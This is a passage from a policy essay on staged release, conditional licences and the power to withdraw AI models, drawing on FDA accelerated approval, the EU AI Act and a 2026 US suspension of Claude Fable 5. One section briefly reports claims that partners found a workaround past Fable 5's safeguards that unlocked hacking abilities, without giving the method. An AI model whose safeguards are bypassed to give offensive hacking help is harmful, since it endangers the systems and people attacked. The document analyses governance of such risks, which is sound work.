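Waiting at those gates is expensive for a model with a short life. Suppose a model leads the market for 120 days, and the developer offers it to 1 per cent of customers for 15 days, to 10 per cent for another 15, and then to everyone. The developer loses about 24 per cent of the sales it could have made. Two 60-day stages would take up all 120 days. Rivals' progress can also determine the timetable. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them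 without adequate safeguards. Once other companies had such models, continuing to restrict Mythos Preview would protect the public much less.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and could meet its security requirements. They could show whether the model was good at finding flaws, but they were unlikely to use it for crime or ask it for help in a personal crisis. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. The board could select a wider range of people, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings. If the law allowed it, the board, rather than the company, could also decide when to widen access.

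Staging works least well for published weights, which a developer can't recall. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone only because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. In the 2026 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues find that if nobody can undo the first release, the two-stage policy reduces to a single choice, in which the regulator should allow a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and otherwise forbid it. That version of the model doesn't include other ways of learning. If more tests are possible before publication, option value is a reason to do them first.

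A developer can offer a model through its own website before publishing the weights, and learn how people use the model while the developer can still switch it off. This won't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer should also let testers try to remove them by retraining the model on the developer's computers. The developer also has to keep the weights secure during this stage. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

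## Conditional licences and the power to withdraw

Even a careful staged release leaves some safety questions unanswered, because rare or slow harms may appear only after wide use. An authority can still allow the product to be sold under a *conditional licence*, which requires the owner to supply further evidence later and keep up stated safeguards. If the owner doesn't do both, the licence lapses or the authority can withdraw it.

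A complete conditional licence specifies what the owner may do now, what evidence it must submit and when, who judges that evidence, and what happens if it is late or unfavourable. For example, a regulator might let a company sell a diagnostic program to 20 hospitals for a year, provided the company submits a study of patients' outcomes by the tenth month. If the study was missing or an independent panel rejected it, the hospitals would go back to their old software. Regulators can easily leave the fallback vague, since nobody needs it on the day of approval.

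### Licences that expire and licences that continue

The choice between a licence that expires and one that continues until revoked matters most when the evidence is mixed and officials can't agree. Suppose a regulator has to decide on 20 products in this position. Half would each do 30 units of damage and half would each bring 10 units of benefit, but nobody can tell which is which. If the licences continue, all 20 products stay on sale and society loses 200 units overall. If they expire, society neither gains nor loses. But if each harmful product did only 5 units of damage, letting the licences continue would bring a net gain of 50. The better default therefore depends on how much damage the harmful products do compared with the benefit of the others.

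The default also affects how quickly the owner looks for evidence. Suppose a drug earns its owner $30 million a month and has a 40 per cent chance of failing its follow-up trial. Under a licence that continues until revoked, finishing the trial a year late preserves $360 million of sales if the drug fails and costs nothing if it succeeds, so the delay is worth $144 million on average. Under a licence that expires on the trial's planned completion date, the same delay gains nothing if the drug fails and loses $360 million of sales if it succeeds, an average loss of $216 million.

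In practice an expiry date can be much weaker than this. The European Union's conditional licence for drugs lasts one year, but if the company applies for renewal in time, the licence stays valid until the European Commission decides. Translarna, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, received one in 2014. The EU's scientific advisers recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the Commission sent their opinion back for reconsideration. The licence did not end until March 2025.

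American law has a similar rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. If Congress wanted a licence for an AI model to end on its stated expiry date, it would have to say so.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

Most of the evidence on conditional licences comes from the FDA. A drug company ordinarily has to show that its drug helps patients in a way that matters to them, such as by letting them live longer, which can take many years. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious illnesses with few good treatments, for which the company can rely on a *surrogate measure* such as the shrinking of a tumour. The surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024, *Clinical Benefit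 and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*). The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether the drug provides that benefit.

A surrogate can mislead. A tumour may shrink and then grow back, or the drug's side effects may cancel out what the patient gained.

Liu and colleagues followed cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, counting each use of a drug separately. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports their results for the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up.

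| Status | Approvals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 7 | 15% |

But only 20 of the 46 approvals (43 per cent) had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, according to *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research. The FDA had therefore converted at least nine approvals without that evidence, in some cases because it accepted another surrogate endpoint.

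The FDA grants these licences knowing that some of the drugs will turn out not to work, so the ten withdrawals are not a sign of failure. Parikh, Hubbard and Wang (2023), in *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit*, report a similar share, 15 of 65, over a longer period. The conversions are more worrying. A surrogate can sometimes be good enough for regular approval, but a company that had to prove its drug benefits patients and supplied another surrogate has not really met the condition.

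Withdrawals seem to have become faster. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that between 2013 and 2017 the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Some of the fall in withdrawal time is probably due to limited follow-up, because a drug approved in 2017 could have been on sale for little more than seven years when the study appeared in 2024, too short a time for a withdrawal after 9.9 years. Ten withdrawals are also a very small sample for measuring a trend.

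### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, relying mainly on a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth prematurely. About 36 per cent of the women given the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those given a placebo. The FDA used delivery before 37 weeks as a surrogate for the benefit that mattered, which was healthier babies.

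The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009 but took about nine years. Once American doctors could prescribe the drug, few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and roughly three quarters of the 1,708 women in the trial lived outside the United States. In March 2019 the company announced that the drug had failed. Among women who received it, 11.0 per cent delivered before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent of those given a placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

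The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre formally proposed it a year later, and Covis, which had bought the company that owned Makena, demanded a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Covis then offered to give up the drug after a winding-down period. The FDA's leaders refused and ended the approval immediately in April 2023, four years after the failed trial and twelve years after the drug went on sale.

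Covis could argue from the evidence that the drug might still have helped women at high risk of premature birth, because the women in the later trial had a much lower risk than those in the original one. But a company can make that kind of argument about almost any failed trial, and the licence included no rule for whether such doubt would count for or against keeping the drug on the market.

### The 2022 law

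In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The FDA must now set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date, and companies must report progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the formal hearing, which Covis had used, with a shorter procedure of written notice, a meeting and a written appeal.

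The new power should help with recruitment, because patients are more willing to join a trial before they can get the drug from their doctor. It would not have been enough for Makena, whose trial was already running in 2011. For a drug like that, the FDA would have needed to require nearly full enrolment before approval.

The FDA has used this power. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug. The maker, Regeneron, said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. The FDA used this hold point before anyone depended on the drug, to avoid a harder decision later.

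An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes let the agency withdraw drugs "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024). The first test was Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide), a blood-cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had raised concern that patients were dying sooner. The FDA confirmed its withdrawal in February 2024, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's coverage of the JAMA study. The formal process took about seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena.

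Pepaxto was an easy test, though, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. The law's effect on a popular drug is still unclear, and the 46 approvals that Liu and colleagues followed for more than five years all predate the law.

### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

A company cannot sell a drug while it contests the FDA's refusal to approve it, but it can usually keep selling an approved drug while it contests a proposed withdrawal. If the drug earns ten times what the legal fight costs each month, the company profits from fighting even if it is certain to lose. Makena's sales reached about $387 million in 2017, although generic competitors later took much of the market.

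Existing users can also make withdrawal harder. A woman who has taken Makena and had a healthy baby may credit the drug and speak up for it, though she can't know whether she would have done just as well without the injections. Officials may be reluctant too, because withdrawing a drug can look like admitting they were wrong to approve it. Staw's experiment on personal responsibility suggests such an effect, although attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results.

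Some reluctance to withdraw a product is reasonable, because the disruption to its users can outweigh the harm prevented. That reason applies poorly to Makena, because users have little to lose when a drug has no demonstrated benefit. Most of the four years therefore probably went on procedure and the dispute over high-risk women.

### Making the later decision easier

The simplest remedy is an expiry date with no automatic extension. This pushes the owner to finish on time, but a good product could then leave the market because the regulator was slow. To reduce that risk, the regulator could be required to decide by a fixed date. The licence could also be narrowed instead of ending, for example to cover only the patients or customers who already depend on the product.

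With a bond, a company loses part of its deposit for each month of delay. The drug that earns $30 million a month has a 40 per cent chance of failing its trial, so its maker gains $12 million on average from each month that the result is delayed. A charge of more than $12 million a month would remove that reason to delay. After a failed trial, the charge would have to be higher, because the maker then gains $30 million, less legal costs, from each month that it delays withdrawal. The authority could return the money to an owner that contested a withdrawal and won. Small firms might struggle to raise the deposit, but they could pay a surety company to guarantee it. The surety's fee would reflect an outsider's view of their chances.

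Insurance deals with harm to users instead of delay. An insurer that expects to pay for damage will charge more for a risky product, and the licence could lapse if the owner lost its cover. But insurers set prices from past claims, and frontier models have produced few. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so insurance would work better for ordinary failures than for a catastrophe.

Another remedy is to have different people make the second decision. The 2022 drug law partly requires this by barring officials who helped propose a withdrawal, other than the head of the FDA, from hearing the company's appeal. This protects the company from officials who have already decided against it, but it doesn't protect the public when the officials who approved a drug are reluctant to propose withdrawing it. To reduce that bias, an authority would have to assign new people to read the trial results and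 decide whether to start the withdrawal process.

Officials can also agree the trigger for withdrawal in advance. In 2011 the FDA could have stated how large a reduction in early births the confirmatory trial had to show, and that it would withdraw approval if the trial fell short. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading, which the exchanges set while markets are calm. Officials can't foresee everything when they set a trigger, and an owner will try to negotiate a lenient one. But the two sides can settle on a number much more easily before the owner has customers.

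### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also require the developer to comply with its duties under the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also covers products that customers already have.

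Before any of this, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This resembles a conditional licence issued after release. The developer keeps selling the model but must provide the safeguards, and the Commission judges whether it has done so.

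But the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. A developer that breaks its commitments risks a fine but does not automatically lose its market. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. This protects developers from hold-up, but a contested withdrawal could easily take longer than the few months for which a model leads the market.

The Commission has had these powers too briefly for anyone to know how willing it is to use them. Its most useful power may be the binding commitment, because a threat to require a safeguard is more credible than a threat to withdraw a working model from millions of Europeans.

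### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order has already led a developer to withdraw AI models from its users. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

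Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, which is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the rule that giving technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into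 Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules do not treat source code as "released" just because an expert could laboriously reconstruct it from the finished program.

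Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible because some answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. The House apparently thought existing law did not cover such access, which supports the Harvard essay's reading.

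The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

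If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Outsiders can't determine whether it is right. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but officials did not publish one. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

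The suspension also had drawbacks for defenders. Gizmodo reported complaints that American security professionals could no longer use the models to protect their own systems. When Fable 5 returned, its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

The case is good evidence that a government can withdraw a model after release, even when the developer is rich and the product is popular. But Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and customers still had Anthropic's earlier models. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with the company, too. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a year-old model made by a developer it liked.

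### Power without a written condition

Anthropic won the models' return partly by promising officials early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The outcome looks like a conditional licence but lacks several features of one.

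| Permission | What the owner owes | Deadline | Who judges | If the evidence is late or bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US accelerated approval | A confirmatory trial | Dates set by the FDA | The FDA | Sales continue until the FDA withdraws approval |
| EU conditional drug licence | Further studies | Set in the licence, with yearly renewal | The Commission, on scientific advice | Sales continue while the Commission considers a renewal |
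| Binding commitments under the EU AI Act | Safeguards the developer has offered | Set case by case | The Commission | Sales continue, with possible fines |
| Fable 5 after 30 June | Early access and reports on safeguards | None published | The Commerce Department | Access continues unless the department acts again |

Kessler's evidence to Congress in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), shows that there were few internal checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said that letters like Anthropic's don't necessarily get the same review. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

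Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a leader of the White House's AI task force, went further in October. He promised to use a range of executive powers against uncooperative companies, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* reports that he gave the June controls as an example. Requiring companies to cooperate is a much vaguer condition than requiring them to finish a particular trial by 2028.

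The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive can take a model off the market without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal. It fears that a president could use safety as a pretext to punish a company for a model's political opinions. This is an extreme form of hold-up, because a developer that has spent billions can't find out in advance what would make it lose the right to sell.

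Companies can still sue over export-control orders, so Cato goes slightly too far in suggesting that the courts are closed. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable 5 order on 23 June. But the export-control law exempts these decisions from the usual rules on notice, hearings and court review of federal agencies. A challenger mostly has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it judged the evidence badly. The government also lifted the controls a week after the suit.

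Michael said on 4 November that the task force would set out within a week or two the laws that apply to AI developers (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A list would help companies, but it would not limit officials' discretion under those laws. Several bills in Congress would create a formal power to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's legal summary *United States*. California published its own proposals that month, including continuing oversight of developers and a way to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

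After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale that could serve as a trigger. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easily others could find it or turn it into a real attack. By Anthropic's account, the June method would score very low on the first measure, while the government's account implies a high score. With such a scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but a third party could have tested the disputed point. Congress should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it would restrain, but independent testers could use this one as a starting point.

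### What withdrawal can achieve

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can stop new use within hours, as Anthropic did, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. Programs that customers wrote with a faulty model will still contain its mistakes, and a rival model trained on its answers will keep what it learned.

Disruption to customers can also make withdrawing a model more harmful than keeping it. In the earlier example of a fully released model, society would lose 20 by keeping it and 50 by withdrawing it. If customers could fall back on an older model, the loss from disruption might be only 5, and the regulator should switch the new one off. A licence could therefore require the developer to keep an earlier model available. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale by having Claude Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks.

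The developer and its customers should also practise the switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. A drill would reveal which hospitals or banks have no alternative while there is still time to arrange one. Governments have little experience of this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examines have reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. It recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers keep the ability to reduce a model's functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

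None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can stop or track goods at a physical point, and a file that thousands of people have downloaded has no such point. An authority could still order hosting sites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would end most casual and commercial use, but criminals with their own chips would keep their copies. In the earlier comparison, releasing first was better than reviewing first only if withdrawal had at least a 96 per cent chance of success, and nobody could honestly promise that for published weights. An authority that wants conditions on such a model has to enforce them before publication.
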